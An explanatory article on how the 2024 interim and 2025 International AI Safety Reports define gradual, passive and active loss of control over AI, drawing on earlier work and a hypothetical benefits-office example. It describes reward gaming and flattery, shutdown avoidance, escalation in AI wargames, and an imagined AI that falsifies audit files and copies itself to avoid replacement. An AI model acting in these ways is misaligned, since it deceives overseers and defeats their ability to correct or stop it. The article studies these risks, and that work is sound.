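# Gradual and passive loss of control in the 2024 interim and 2025 International AI Safety Reports

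## The reports and the idea of slow loss of control before May 2024

The International AI Safety Reports are scientific assessments of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how people might reduce them. Countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support the work in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chaired it. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full version, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris. Both discuss the possibility that people lose control of AI. People usually imagine this as a machine that deceives its operators or resists shutdown. In a slower version,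 people hand decisions to AI systems, stop checking them, and later find that they cannot take the decisions back. Several writers had developed the slower version in print before May 2024.

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report and 96 to the full one. They include an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on the drafts. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated the panel's members, and the OECD also nominated a member for the full report. The UK government supplied a secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any government or any single contributor, including Bengio. The full report aims to inform policymaking and "does not recommend specific policies". The interim report is similarly limited to identifying risks and evaluating technical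 methods for assessing and reducing them.

Both editions cover only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The experts chose it because it had advanced particularly fast and, according to the full report, because researchers had studied its risks less. Much of what people have already observed about handing decisions to machines comes from narrower systems, such as stock-trading algorithms, recommendation feeds and medical software, which fall outside the reports' focus. Earlier writers on slow loss of control relied on those cases.

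Each edition sorts risks into three categories:

- **Malicious use** covers people who use AI to do harm, for example through fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** covers unreliable products, bias and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** covers the labour market, the global divide in AI, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright.

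Both editions therefore class loss of control as a malfunction. This category fits a system that goes wrong and escapes its operators better than it fits a slow handover, since people could give up control to systems that work as intended.

### Slow failure in print, 2019 to 2023

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), published an essay called *What failure looks like*. Its first part describes a scenario he called "going out with a whimper". Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure over a short time, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, but badly on the goals behind those measures, such as actually preventing crime, because success there gives no quick and reliable signal. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies for improving the measure.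 A police force that optimises for few complaints and a public sense of security may at first deliver real safety, but eventually it gets good figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice and correct the measure. As the systems grow more complex, people leave the corrections to automated trial and error too, which again optimises for something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it is.

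Christiano meant this as a picture of what happens if people fail to solve alignment. In the comments under the essay, he wrote that his median outcome was that they solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that a half-controlled world would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would slide to near-total loss of control. They disagreed about whether people could still reverse the handover by the time they noticed it. Christiano returned to this in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and the system could stop them from rolling the changes back. Both men were reasoning about incentives and power,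 and had no observed case of such a handover to draw on.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety treat slow loss of control as a result of the "AI race", which they list as a separate source of catastrophe from "rogue AIs". They argue that a company that keeps human workers after AI has become cheaper and faster will lose to one that replaces them, much as a clothing company with manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms. As AI systems take on more of the work, society's problems become faster and more complicated, and the only practical way to handle them is to rely on AI even more. People then have little reason to learn skills, and they become dependent on AI, ignorant of how their civilisation works and "no longer in effective control", a state the paper calls enfeeblement. Hendrycks and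 his colleagues expected a "gradual slide into dependence" rather than a violent coup. They give historical examples of competition eroding safety. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and manufacture the Pinto in only 25 months, and the car reached customers with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing's haste to match Airbus contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. These cases do not show that a whole society can forget how to run itself, and the paper supports that step with an argument and a comparison with the film *WALL-E*.

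Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, sorts harms by who is accountable for them. The first question in its decision tree is whether a unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for the technology. If so, the harm falls into one of five types, from accidents to weapons built by states, depending on what the group expected and intended. If not, it falls under "diffusion of responsibility", which Critch and Russell compare to a tragedy of the commons. They illustrate it with a story about a "production web", in which managers adopt software that recommends business decisions and then let it run their staff. Soon companies in every industry automate their management. Fully automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they make deals faster, and firms that insist on human workers cannot match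 their prices. Eventually a group of automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing supplies all of its own inputs. From then on, nothing in its production or consumption gives it a reason to protect human well-being. The companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone is sure that they do not, the facilities meet so many basic needs that people cannot stop them.

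Critch and Russell label the production web as fiction but support it with looser precedents, such as the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. Their most practical suggestion is an oversight body that would assess, among other things, whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the automated economy. Later researchers have continued to study the accountability problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes nine categories of conditions under which nobody can be held to account for AI, and describes a newer mechanism in which AI systems train other AI systems or launch sub-agents, leaving no fixed chain of responsibility.

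### The UK government's paper of October 2023

The UK government (2023) published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit opened. Its chapter on loss of control lists two contributing factors. One is that humans increasingly hand over important decisions to AI and find it ever harder to take them back. The other is that AI systems "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The two can occur together, because a system to which people have already given significant control will probably find it easier to gain more. The paper drew this distinction 15 months before the January 2025 report named the two kinds "passive" and "active", though the chapter uses only "actively", not "passive". The government updated the paper in April 2025, but its change log mentions only a new annex of scenarios, so the distinction very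 probably dates from the original.

The paper explains the handover mainly by cost. Organisations already deploy misaligned systems, which behave in ways their developers did not intend. The paper's examples include recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. Organisations keep such systems, and give them more to do, because the systems are cheaper than human decision-makers or at least as effective. Reliance also grows because users overestimate the reliability of generative AI and because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation without enough checking. As the economy comes to depend on AI, restoring human control costs more. Society may then drift away from its long-term interests, although no developer intended that. The paper compares this with climate change, which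 is difficult to stop even though many people can see it happening.

The UK paper's heading for this part refers to handing over control to "misaligned" systems, so it assumes a fault in the systems. Enfeeblement does not strictly require one. In the account by Hendrycks and colleagues, people could lose their skills while depending on systems that do exactly what their users ask.

According to the UK government, an AI system that actively reduces human control would need both the disposition to do so, whether because a bad actor gave it that aim or because it had acquired unintended goals, and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The UK government calls the likelihood of loss of control in general controversial. It adds that experts significantly disagree about the likelihood and timing of the active route, but gives no such separate warning for the handover.

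At the summit, a roundtable led by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, discussed loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023), participants judged the AI systems of the time relatively easy to control, because they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time. This judgement was about what AI systems could do in late 2023, so it offers little reassurance about the gradual handover of control, which depends on what people choose to delegate and how closely they keep checking it.

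Many of the people behind these earlier texts later worked on the reports. Bengio and Christiano sat on the expert panel that reviewed the UK paper. Christiano became a senior adviser to the interim report before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, Russell was a senior adviser to both editions, and Mazeika was in both writing groups. Hendrycks appears in the interim report's acknowledgements. The people drafting the interim report therefore had easy access to these ideas, though we can't tell from a list of contributors whose arguments reached the text.

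### Why "gradual" and "passive" are different properties

"Gradual" describes the speed at which people lose control, and "passive" describes the AI's part in the loss. Suppose a woman hires a bookkeeper to manage her household's money. She checks every entry in the first year, only glances at the totals by the fifth, and no longer knows which accounts exist by the tenth. Her loss of control is gradual because it took years, and passive because the bookkeeper was honest throughout and would return the papers if she asked. If she had signed everything over to him in one afternoon, the loss would have been passive but sudden. If he had moved small sums into his own name over ten years and falsified the statements, it would have been active but gradual. If he had changed all the passwords overnight, it would have been active and sudden. An audit of the bookkeeper's honesty would detect only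 the two active cases, because in the passive ones what changed was how much she delegated and how often she checked.

The texts from before May 2024 contain AI versions of most of these combinations. Critch and Russell give the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real case of diffused responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. None of the algorithms was resisting anybody, and people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story about automated warfare in which military leaders spend years giving AI systems more and more authority to retaliate, because each side fears that the other will react faster. Then one system detects an attack that is not there, and the war is over almost immediately, before anyone understands how it began, although no AI in the story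 is trying to escape control.

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a slow but active process in which AI systems seek influence for themselves. At first they gain it by being useful and looking harmless. For example, they earn money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that people consult them more. They stop cooperating only when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. To an outsider, the early years of this scenario would look much like ordinary delegation. Christiano admitted in the comments that the period of passive loss of control in the first part "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, because he expected AI progress to be extremely fast by then.

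Whether an AI system is passive is harder to settle than how quickly control is lost, because optimising for a bad measure can produce behaviour that looks like resistance. In the first part of Christiano's essay, companies end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators, and the combined optimisation of millions of systems pursuing simple goals works against attempts at reform. He saw no clear line between a system whose measure has broken down completely and one that is not even pursuing the measure. Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI "selfish" if it automates a task and leaves many people without jobs, even if it has no notion of what a human is. By that usage, an AI that resists no one and does what the company that bought it wanted can still count as expanding its influence at people's expense.

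## May 2024: loss of control in the interim report

The interim report of May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, covers loss of control in about three pages at the end of its part on malfunctions. It uses the term for possible futures in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced general-purpose AI agents", even once it is clear that they are causing harm. An agent here is a general-purpose AI system that can interact with the world by itself, plan ahead and pursue goals. Agents could do very little in spring 2024, but some AI companies hoped to build agents that would complete long tasks with little or no human oversight.

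### What the definition covers

The definition requires that society can no longer constrain an agent, but it doesn't specify why or how long the loss took. An agent that has copied itself onto thousands of computers could meet the definition, and so could one that runs so much of a country's hospital logistics that switching it off would do too much harm.

The 2024 wording excludes some slow cases, though. The woman with the honest bookkeeper can still constrain him, even if she knows very little about her own accounts. Under this wording, she loses control only when she can no longer manage without him. Christiano's slow scenario also fits the wording poorly, because people who never agree that anything is wrong might never find out whether they could still intervene.

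The word "agents" narrows the definition further, because it excludes software that does not plan or pursue goals in the world. A hospital can still come to follow such software without question, for example when it only recommends which patients to treat first. The interim report's executive summary has a slightly different definition, in which society can no longer constrain general-purpose AI "systems". That would include the hospital's software. But the summary links the risk only to efforts to build autonomous AI, and its passage on loss of control does not mention people handing decisions over.

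The key points at the head of the full section attribute loss of control to a combination of social factors, such as pressure to delegate decisions to AI, and technical factors, such as the limits of existing techniques for influencing how AI behaves. The section then discusses four risk factors, the third of which is delegation.

### Gamed objectives and power-seeking

The interim report calls an AI system controllable when people can meaningfully determine or constrain its behaviour. The report says a lack of control is not harmful in itself but makes various harms much more likely. It describes the systems of early 2024 as controllable and discusses what might change that.

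The interim report begins with AI systems that "game" their objectives by achieving them in ways nobody intended. For example, a chatbot may get better ratings by adjusting its stated opinion to match the user's, whether or not that opinion is true. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind researchers and cited in the interim report, gives a simpler example. Designers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it whenever it hit a target along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the AI kept circling through the same targets to collect more rewards.

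The boat's mistake was obvious to anyone watching. The chatbot's flattery is harder to notice, because a user who is told he is right has less reason to check. The evidence was mixed on whether gaming gets worse as AI improves, and the interim report leaves the question open. More capable systems can find more ways to reach an objective, and researchers had seen gaming become more common as capability increased. But some of the more capable models had become easier to control, because developers had better tools for training and overseeing them.

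The next factor comes from mathematical models of agents that pursue a goal. In a toy example, an agent can end up in one of four states. In one of them it is off, and it can reach the other three only if it keeps running. If its goal is chosen at random, so that each state is equally likely to be the one it values most, being off is the best outcome for one goal in four. For the other three goals, an agent that plans well will avoid being switched off, even though survival was never part of its goal. The more states the running agent can choose from, the smaller the share of goals for which being off is best. The published models are more general, and in them many agents also accumulate resources and interfere with oversight.

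Gabriel and colleagues state the conditions for this behaviour without appealing to random goals. They imagine an assistant that compares plans by some measure of success. It becomes dangerous if extra money, power or energy would greatly raise its score and the measure differs a lot from what people want. The assistant then has reason to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both raise its score.

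The interim report is cautious about applying the mathematics to real systems. Most of the models assume a randomly chosen goal, but developers substantially influence the goals their systems acquire. Philosophical work also suggests that even a random goal does not imply all of the behaviours in question. One mathematical result and some early experiments gave weak support for them under more realistic conditions. In case studies, AI systems also learned to create false beliefs in others without being told to, because this helped them reach a goal.

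These models describe agents that resist being switched off, so they have little bearing on a slow handover of control. If too much came to depend on an agent, people could be unable to switch it off even if it did not resist.

### The paragraph on delegation

The interim report covers delegation in one five-sentence paragraph, which opens with the claim that the risk of loss of control could grow if people entrust AI with "increasingly critical responsibilities". According to the rest of the paragraph, economic pressure may favour automation even where the consequences are bad, unless somebody intervenes. Over-reliance on AI agents would make oversight harder, and automated decisions in government, the military and the courts might raise concerns about AI's influence on important decisions. Each claim has citations, but the cited works differ considerably in how far they support the opening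 claim.

For economic pressure, the citation is to Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, an essay by a Stanford economist. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a worker already does, from augmentation, in which a machine lets workers do something new. Both raise productivity, but he argues that three groups have too much incentive to automate:

- **Technologists** like to copy human abilities because they already know that the task is possible.
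- **Business executives** see wages as the largest item in almost every budget, and they can swap in a machine for one task and measure the saving without redesigning the whole business.
- **Policymakers** tax labour more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

Brynjolfsson adds that the market does not correct for this. When a worker loses a job, much of the harm falls on the family and community, and the company that automated the job does not bear it. This is good support for the claim that companies may automate too much unless governments intervene.

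But his worry is about which people hold power. Much of the knowledge a business needs used to exist only in its workers' heads, which gave them a say in how the business ran. Once a machine holds that knowledge, an owner can buy and concentrate it. People without jobs might still receive a share of the wealth, but they would depend on "those in control of the technology" to keep paying it. The trap in his title is a state in which people without power have no way to improve their position, while other people remain in control.

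For society to become unable to constrain its AI, the owners would have to lose control as well. The companies' boards do lose control in Critch and Russell's production web, but the owners do not in *The Turing Trap*. Brynjolfsson also denies that the outcome is fixed. He wants governments to remove the excess incentives, and he cites his 2018 research, which found no occupation among 950 in which machine learning could do every task. That finding is dated, since general-purpose AI can do many things that the machine learning of 2018 could not, but his point about incentives does not depend on it.

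### Over-reliance on assistants

The interim report cites Gabriel and colleagues on over-reliance. Their chapters on trust and relationships explain how it could happen. People may trust an assistant too much because marketing exaggerates its abilities, more autonomous systems seem more competent, and chatbots write believable text even when it is false. The danger is greatest in tasks the user does not understand. Someone who asks an assistant to manage her finances because she knows little about finance is also less able to notice its mistakes. People can also unlearn skills.

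The same study describes material dependence, in which giving up the assistant would make the user worse off. For example, a visually impaired person might decide not to register for a healthcare programme that would help him get around the city, because his assistant already does this. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, he is left without help from either. Similarly, in early 2023 the company Luka discontinued some features of Replika, a companion chatbot that users relied on for emotional support. Gabriel and colleagues argue that developers who create this kind of dependence owe their users care, including steps to protect them if the service ends.

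This explains well why a person might stop checking and then be unable to go back, which is the explanation the interim report needs. But the harm in these examples comes from the developer's power over the user, so control moves from one group of people to another, as it does with Brynjolfsson's workers. The study also gives a reason to doubt that reliance always grows. It cites a review of experiments in which people's trust in virtual assistants and embedded AI started high and fell with use, possibly because the systems did not meet expectations. Most studies of this kind took place in controlled settings, so they can't establish what happens over years of daily use.

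### Government, courts and the military

The interim report says that automating public decisions "might elevate concerns" about AI's influence, which is weaker than saying that anyone would lose control. It cites two papers from 2020 and 2021 on automated decision-making in government, an article on the limits of AI in criminal sentencing, and an experiment on war.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They set up a wargame in which eight AI agents each led a fictional country. The same language model ran all eight agents in each game, and they tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each game lasted 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. On every turn, the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike, and another model described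 the consequences to all of them. Some games began peacefully, others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

All five models showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. The agents tended to start arms races, and the jumps in violence were hard to predict. In rare cases an agent launched nuclear weapons. Some of the agents' stated reasons were based on deterrence and on striking first. The models date from 2023, and Rivera and colleagues warn that the details of the prompts probably affected the results.

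No people took part in the game, so it shows what could go wrong if governments gave such models authority to act, but not whether officials would give them that authority or stop supervising them. The argument most relevant to slow loss of control is in the paper's introduction, where Rivera and colleagues compare an AI that acts on its own with one that advises a human who decides. They think the second is more likely and seems safer. But a conflict involves so much information that decision-makers may come to rely on the advice and carry it out "with minimal deliberation", which in effect leaves the AI in charge.

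Among the works discussed here, this comes closest to describing people who lose control to the AI itself, though the human still signs every order and the AI does nothing to stop him from refusing. In 2023, members of the US Congress proposed a law to require human oversight of decisions about nuclear weapons. Such a law would prevent the first arrangement, but an official who approves whatever the AI recommends might still comply with the law. The paper's evidence for the argument is thin, consisting of a footnote that says researchers have observed over-reliance in other contexts.

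The last sentence of the delegation paragraph is about a different concern, that some people have stated an interest in building uncontrolled AI agents on purpose. Gabriel and colleagues describe a crude attempt, possibly a joke, in which an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT with goals that included destroying humanity, and it began searching Google for weapons. This is closer to malicious use than to delegation, since the person who starts such an agent doesn't want it to do useful work for them.

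### Dangerous capabilities and the missing labels

The fourth factor is a set of abilities that could make loss of control much more likely. The interim report lists finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, persuading people, automating AI research, and copying and adapting without human help, along with planning and using memory, which let an agent work for longer by itself. It describes all of these abilities as limited in May 2024. Hacking and self-copying would matter most to an AI trying to get away from its operators. Persuasion and automated research could also matter in a slow handover, because a persuasive adviser is harder to overrule and a company that automates its AI research has delegated building the next system.

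The interim report lists delegation as one of four factors that could raise the risk of a single outcome, and it describes no separate scenario in which delegation alone is the cause. Its section on loss of control does not use "active" and "passive" as labels. Unlike the UK government's paper, it also does not present a handover alongside active resistance.

The claim that delegation "could increase the risk" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that delegation is dangerous because it gives more power to an AI that might misbehave, in which case better alignment would remove most of the danger. It could also mean that people can delegate so much to well-behaved AI that they lose the ability to take control back. Better alignment might make this more likely by giving people more reason to trust the AI. The key points fit the first reading better, because they describe social and technical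 factors acting together, while the over-reliance claim is compatible with both.

The literature of the time allowed a different arrangement. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks published three months later, has separate headings for over-reliance and for the loss of human agency and autonomy. Under the second, it notes that organisations may hand control to AI to cut costs or stay competitive. Readers can find slow loss of control there by its heading, whereas in the interim report they have to look within a list of risk factors, then turn to other chapters for competition between developers and for the labour market, where *The Turing Trap* appears again.

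### Consequences and the comparison with computer viruses

The interim report points out that even an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. It compares them to computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse. It cites a 1989 article on the Internet worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

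The comparison supports the limited point that whether people can regain control of something is separate from how much damage it does. Software can escape control permanently while most of life goes on as before, so not every loss of control ends in disaster.

The comparison with computer viruses is much less helpful for a slow handover, because nobody depends on a virus. Victims lose nothing by deleting one, and the difficulty is that there are always more copies. An AI system that runs payments or schedules surgery might exist as a single copy, and everybody might know where it is, but removing it would stop the payments and the surgery. The internet also survived viruses partly because people who understood their networks kept cleaning and repairing them. In a slow loss of control, people would be losing those skills.

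The interim report also discusses hypothetical futures, explored by some researchers, in which very advanced autonomous agents cause catastrophic harm to people, especially when people are an obstacle to the agents' goals. In these accounts, the agents often cause harm through abilities such as hacking and persuasion. The consequences discussed therefore range from viruses that society can live with to catastrophe, but they do not include a society that is prosperous, dependent on AI and unable to change course, which is where Hendrycks and colleagues expected enfeeblement to lead.

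## January 2025: the report separates active from passive loss of control

The full report of January 2025 redefines loss of control as hypothetical futures in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's ...". It also defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways.

### What the new definition covers

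The interim report defined loss of control by whether society could still constrain harmful AI agents, while the 2025 report defines it by whether anyone controls the AI. Suppose a government wants to stop an AI system, but the company that runs it refuses and the government can't force it to comply. This arguably meets the 2024 definition, because society can't constrain the system. It does not meet the 2025 definition, because the company still controls it. The new wording therefore excludes the outcome that worried Brynjolfsson, in which workers lose their say to the people who own the machines.

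In other respects, the new definition is broader. It replaces "agents" with "systems", so hospital software that only recommends which patients to treat first can now count. It also no longer mentions harm, which fits Christiano's slow scenario because the people in it may never agree that anything is wrong.

For slow cases, the most important change is that control now includes the ability to oversee. In 2024 it was enough that people could constrain an AI, so the woman with the honest bookkeeper remained in control because she could still dismiss him. By the 2025 standard, she has neglected her control but still has it if she could check her accounts, and she has lost part of it if they have become too complicated for her. Even then, her case would fall short of the 2025 definition of loss of control, because she could hire an accountant to explain the accounts, which would be a clear path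 to regaining control.

The "clear path" condition also rules out short-lived failures such as the flash crash of 2010, which people reversed. The definition does not settle whether a path to regaining control counts as clear when its consequences are terrible. In the best ending of Critch and Russell's production web story, for example, people shut down the automated companies and then live through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine.

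### How people lose control passively

In the January 2025 report, passive loss of control begins when people delegate important decisions to AI systems. Those decisions may then be too opaque, complex or fast to "allow for or incentivise" meaningful oversight. For example, if a bank's AI rejects a loan without giving a usable reason, the loan officer has nothing to check. If it gives forty pages of reasons, she can't check them before the customer needs an answer. If it makes nine thousand decisions overnight, they have all taken effect before she gets to work. The word "incentivise" also covers more ordinary cases where checking is possible but costs the bank more than the mistakes it would catch, so a sensible manager stops paying for it.

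People may also stop checking a system's decisions because they strongly trust it and nobody requires them to check. The report bases this concern partly on research into automation bias. A law could require officials to review decisions, but an official who trusts the system may sign without reading. The law would also achieve little where decisions are opaque, because officials would be unable to review them.

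Critch and Russell describe a production web in which auditors learn very little because the companies leave few records that people can read. They offer food regulation as a precedent for handling such slow harms. Small amounts of lead in food can gradually damage people's mental health, although nobody notices harm from a single meal. The US Food and Drug Administration protects people from such harms through testing and by requiring shops and pharmacies to keep legible records.

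Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would, because delegating helps them stay ahead of rivals. Competition presumably also makes delegation harder to reverse, since a bank that restored human review would again be slower than other banks.

All this explains why people might stop overseeing AI, but not why they would be unable to start again, which the definition requires. For example, a bank manager who stopped checking a system because she trusted it could soon resume.

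The 2025 report cites two works for its account of passive loss: Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and the paper by Critch and Russell. Russell, a senior adviser to the report, wrote the first and co-wrote the second, so the two citations give less independent support than they appear to. The book uses a simplified model in which one human stands for humanity and one machine stands for all machines. Critch and Russell argue that this is not enough, because harm can also come from many systems interacting.

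Critch and Russell also suggest why people might be unable to go back. Some species of ant feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and then protect the trees because they have no other food. Critch and Russell think people could come to depend on AI in a similar way. They also compare an AI industry to a colony that starts out dependent on its home country and later becomes independent enough to revolt. This second comparison involves active resistance rather than dependence. The report cites the paper for passive loss of control, but the production web story begins with a passive handover and can end in active resistance, with a military conflict between people and the automated companies.

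*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a more systematic account of how people lose control. In its account, control depends on "variety", roughly the range of decisions people can make and actions they can take. Prolonged use of AI can reduce that range by eroding people's skills. An organisation can also reduce it by cutting staff in the false belief that AI can replace them. People can lose control in these ways without any AI gaining it, so an inspector checking for this would have to test the people as well as the AI.

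### Three versions of a benefits office

A diagram in the report divides loss of control into active loss, where AI systems actively undermine human control, and passive loss, where they do not. It then divides active loss into intentional and unintentional, depending on whether somebody designed or instructed the systems to undermine control.

Suppose a city office pays housing benefit to 60,000 households and starts using a general-purpose AI system to assess claims. At first, caseworkers review every assessment. The system makes fewer mistakes than they do, and no rule requires the reviews, so the manager cuts them to a sample and later drops them. A neighbouring city halves its costs in the same way, and the ministry reduces every city's budget to match. The experienced caseworkers retire. Ten years later, a court finds that the office has been underpaying people with irregular incomes,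 and nobody there can work out a claim by hand. Switching the system off would leave 60,000 households without rent money. This loss of control is passive because the system has never hidden anything or disobeyed anyone.

Whether it meets the report's definition depends on what exists outside the office. If other cities still have trained caseworkers, the office can borrow some, which gives it a clear, if expensive, path back. If every office in the country has done the same thing, there may be no such path. This makes passive loss of control hard to see from inside a single organisation, since each manager may assume that others have kept the skills.

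In the intentional version, an engineer at the office believes that caseworkers are prejudiced and that the AI is fairer. Before leaving her job, she instructs the system to keep assessing claims by its own judgement, resist interference and ignore later instructions. The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that, without adequate safeguards, a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system could do something like this. Such a person might want to cause harm, protect the system from outside interference, or put AI in charge for ethical reasons. The report quotes one founding figure in machine learning who said that "we should not resist succession". Researchers have done little work on safeguards against intentional loss of control, and there is little evidence about how many people would want to cause it.

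In the unintentional version, nobody wants the AI to take over. The developer trains the system to reduce successful appeals, hoping this will encourage accurate decisions. The system learns that fewer people appeal when its letters are confusing. Later, with more abilities and wider access to the office's computers, it learns that audits lead to appeals and starts giving the auditors altered files. When the manager orders a replacement, the system copies itself to another server.

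The altered files clearly belong on the active side of the diagram, but the confusing letters are harder to place. They weaken appeals, which are one way of overseeing the office, yet the system may only be trying to keep a number low. A real study cited in the report, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), is similarly hard to place. People with little time rated an AI system's output, and training on their ratings made the output more convincing but increasingly false, with fake quotations that the raters believed were real. Nobody intended this, so it resembles the unintentional branch, where the report discusses it. But it also led people to trust the system more than they should, and misplaced trust is one way people lose control passively.

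The diagram has no category for people who deliberately give up control to an AI that does not resist. For example, a city council might dismiss its caseworkers and destroy the manuals because it thinks AI should decide. That loss of control would be intentional and passive, but the diagram divides only the active side by intention.

The word "intentional" causes confusion. In the diagram, it refers to what people wanted. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which builds on the report's categories, clarifies this in a footnote. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, also counts a loss as intentional when an AI acts by itself to take control. That loss would be unintentional in the safety report's diagram.

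The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges in the diagram's caption that the field has no standard terminology. Later that year, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly found too little in either AI research or other safety-critical industries to support a clear, widely actionable common definition.

### Sudden and gradual scenarios

The caption also mentions a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" scenarios. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) used these terms for two ways AI might cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In a decisive scenario, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. One of the paper's examples is the thought experiment about an AI with the goal of making paperclips, which takes over computers, factories and power grids to make more. In an accumulative scenario, many smaller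 disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the risks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and surveillance is so widespread that people censor themselves. Society keeps functioning until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. Riots follow, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

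According to Kasirzadeh, the two kinds of scenario differ in where the disruption starts, how it spreads and how it develops. The paperclip-maker is a single system that reaches every part of society, and each resource it acquires makes the next one easier to get. In the MISTER story, many AI systems each disrupt a few areas, and the disruptions worsen one another.

The distinction between accumulative and decisive scenarios differs from the one between passive and active loss of control. The definition of an accumulative scenario doesn't depend on whether AI resists people. In the MISTER story, the attackers may fully control the AI they use, and surveillance can do exactly what a government wants. Under the safety report's categories, much of the story would count as malicious use or systemic risk. Passive loss of control also doesn't have to end in collapse. A country full of offices like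 the one above could stay comfortable for generations while nobody was able to take decision-making back from AI.

The distinction between active and passive loss of control also does not match the one between fast and slow. An accumulative scenario builds up slowly but ends with a sudden trigger, and active loss of control can be slow, as in the second part of Christiano's essay. The *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* avoids this confusion by listing active versus passive, intentional versus unintentional, and quick versus accumulative as separate distinctions.

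Kasirzadeh wants central controls for decisive risks, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and a network of monitoring bodies for accumulative risks. Each body would monitor a separate sector and share what it finds, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole financial system. Such a network might notice that job losses and cyberattacks were making each other worse. But it could easily miss the problem at the benefits office, because payments there go out on time, unless somebody checked whether the staff could still assess a claim.

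The MISTER story is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the idea behind it. She also answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity going extinct or losing the chance to recover. She argues that the modern world is far more connected and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but most of the economies it disrupted recovered, so it is much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

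### The test for active loss of control

After the paragraph on passive loss, the 2025 report notes that many discussions concern AI that actively undermines human control, and it devotes the rest of the section to those scenarios. According to the report, the likelihood of active loss depends mainly on whether AI systems will have capabilities that let them undermine human control and whether they would use them to do so.

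The report lists ten proposed capabilities:

- acting as an agent, by planning and carrying out tasks without supervision
- deception
- scheming, which means finding ways to reach a goal by evading oversight
- inferring what people believe and want
- situational awareness, such as knowing when somebody is testing the system
- persuasion
- copying itself and adapting
- developing AI
- cyberattacks
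- general research and development.

Experts don't agree on which combinations of capabilities would be enough for active loss of control. The answer also depends on what people let a system do, such as access critical infrastructure, and on the safeguards around it. Before OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, it tested for all ten capabilities or paid others to do so. One outside organisation reported that o1 had the basic capabilities needed for simple scheming. According to the report, experts nevertheless agreed that the systems of the time posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control.

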